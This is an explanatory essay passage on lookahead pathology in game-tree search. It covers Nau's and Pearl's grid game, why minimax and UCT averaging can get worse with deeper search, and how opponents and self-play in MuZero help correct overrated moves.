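Longer search can make play worse even when the rules are known exactly. *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) showed this with a game invented by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The board is a grid with a random 1 or 0 in each square. The players take turns cutting the board in half and discarding one half, with one player cutting vertically and the other horizontally, until one square remains. The player who moved last wins if that square contains a 1 and loses otherwise.

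Nau analysed players who look a fixed number of moves ahead and evaluate the resulting boards by counting the 1s. They choose a move by minimax, which assumes that each side takes the option with the best value for itself. With seven or fewer moves left, deeper searches tended to give better decisions. In longer games, deeper searches increasingly gave worse ones, as long as they stopped at least two moves before the end. This happened even though counting the 1s becomes much more accurate near the end. Researchers call the effect lookahead pathology.

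Minimax can amplify errors because it selects extreme values. Suppose a player has two moves that both lose, and the evaluation function scores a lost position as won 10% of the time. The current position then looks won if either move does, which happens 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the time. Deeper search helps only if evaluations improve enough with depth to offset such effects. Nau later proved that, for evaluations with certain properties, the pathology occurs in any game with enough moves available at every turn.

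Chess is mostly free of this pathology, and the main reason seems to be that nearby positions have similar values. The squares in Pearl's game are independent of each other, but a chess player who is a queen ahead usually remains ahead after the next few moves. *Pathology in heuristic search* (Luštrek, 2008) added this kind of dependence to a model of game trees and found that it prevented the pathology. It also found that the pathology can appear when an evaluation has too few distinct values.

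Early endings also help. According to *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology*, a pathological game tree stops being pathological if each position is a final win or loss with a high enough probability. When a search reaches a final position, it can use the true result instead of an estimate.

*When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) compared the proposed causes of lookahead pathology. According to the summary in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022), the effect was strongest in games with many moves per turn, little similarity between nearby positions and coarse evaluations. It was not widespread in real games, but it did occur in some parts of chess and some variants of the board game Kalah. Go has many legal moves, which should increase the risk, but MuZero's policy prior focuses the search on a few of them.

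Nguyen and Ramanujan tested whether averaging avoids the problem by studying UCT, which averages values as MuZero does but has no policy prior. In their artificial games, every position is a win for one side. If the player to move can win, at least one move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with a probability they call the critical rate. At a critical rate of 1, such a player always has exactly one winning move.

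Each test used 500 games up to 50 moves long, with searches of 10 to 100,000 simulations. Nguyen and Ramanujan drew the evaluations from the values that the chess program Stockfish gives to won and lost positions, to make them realistic. At a critical rate of 1, longer searches chose worse moves under every setting in the main experiments. At 0.9, the effect was clearest with many possible moves per turn and a lot of exploration, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared.

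They also proved that UCT can show the pathology with perfect evaluations if it explores widely enough. In a game with two available moves per turn and a critical rate of 1, the right move leads to a won position and the wrong move to a lost one. Six moves later, if the search follows every branch, 34.4% of the positions below the right move are wins, compared with 32.8% below the wrong one. The difference halves with every further move, so averaging over a broad, deep tree dilutes correct information along with errors, and the result contains almost no information about which move was right.

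Minimax would choose correctly if the evaluations were perfect. With the realistic evaluations, its choices also got worse as it searched deeper in these games, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 and above. So neither way of combining values is reliable in every game.

The study does not show that MCTS has this problem in actual chess or Go. About 40 to 50% of the chess positions Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled had critical rates above 0.9, but the rate varies between positions in a real game, and MuZero's prior prevents the very broad searches used in the proof. The results do show that an accurate model is not enough to make longer search useful. Looking further ahead must also help in the game itself, and AlphaZero's improvement with longer searches under the exact rules suggests that it does in Go.

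### The opponent and self-play

Including the opponent's moves in the search tree can correct optimistic errors. If the model overrates a move, the search then favours the opponent's replies with the lowest value for the first player. One strong reply, if valued accurately, can be enough to lower the move's value.

The effect can be large. Suppose a player has ten equally good moves, each with ten equally good continuations, and the errors in the 100 final values are independent and standard normal. If the player chooses both steps, the best-looking line is overrated by 2.5 on average, but if an opponent chooses the second step by minimax, the best-looking move is underrated by about 0.7.

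The opponent's choices also create a problem, because an error in the opponent's favour can make a good move look bad. Which kind of error dominates depends partly on who moves last in the search. An opponent does not guarantee better decisions, since two-player games can show lookahead pathology, in which searching deeper leads to worse decisions. *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006) describes the pathology in single-agent search, so it does not require an opponent.

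Planning with a learned model can work well without an opponent. In 2048, a one-player game, Stochastic MuZero did about as well as AlphaZero did with an exact simulator. The opponent's replies may still be part of the reason for MuZero's success in Go, but isolating their effect would require comparing one-player and two-player versions of the same game.

Self-play also corrects errors. If the search overrates a move, MuZero tends to play it. The opponent then searches from the resulting real position and may find the refutation. The lost game becomes training data, and self-play receives updated networks every 1,000 training steps. MuZero also adds random noise to the prior at the root, so it sometimes plays moves that it would otherwise neglect.

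The Atari agents also learn from their mistakes, but an Atari game, unlike a self-play opponent, does not adapt to find an agent's weaknesses, so self-play could be better at exposing overrated moves. Kieto's gains from retraining a model on the policy's own games support the general idea, though they did not involve Go or tree search. MuZero Unplugged did well on most Atari games using only large fixed datasets, so learning from new games is not always essential.

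Self-play can miss errors because the same networks control both sides. If the networks misjudge a type of position, both players may miss the refutation, and the recorded games will not reveal the mistake. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) showed that even Go programs that search with the exact rules have exploitable errors in their evaluations.
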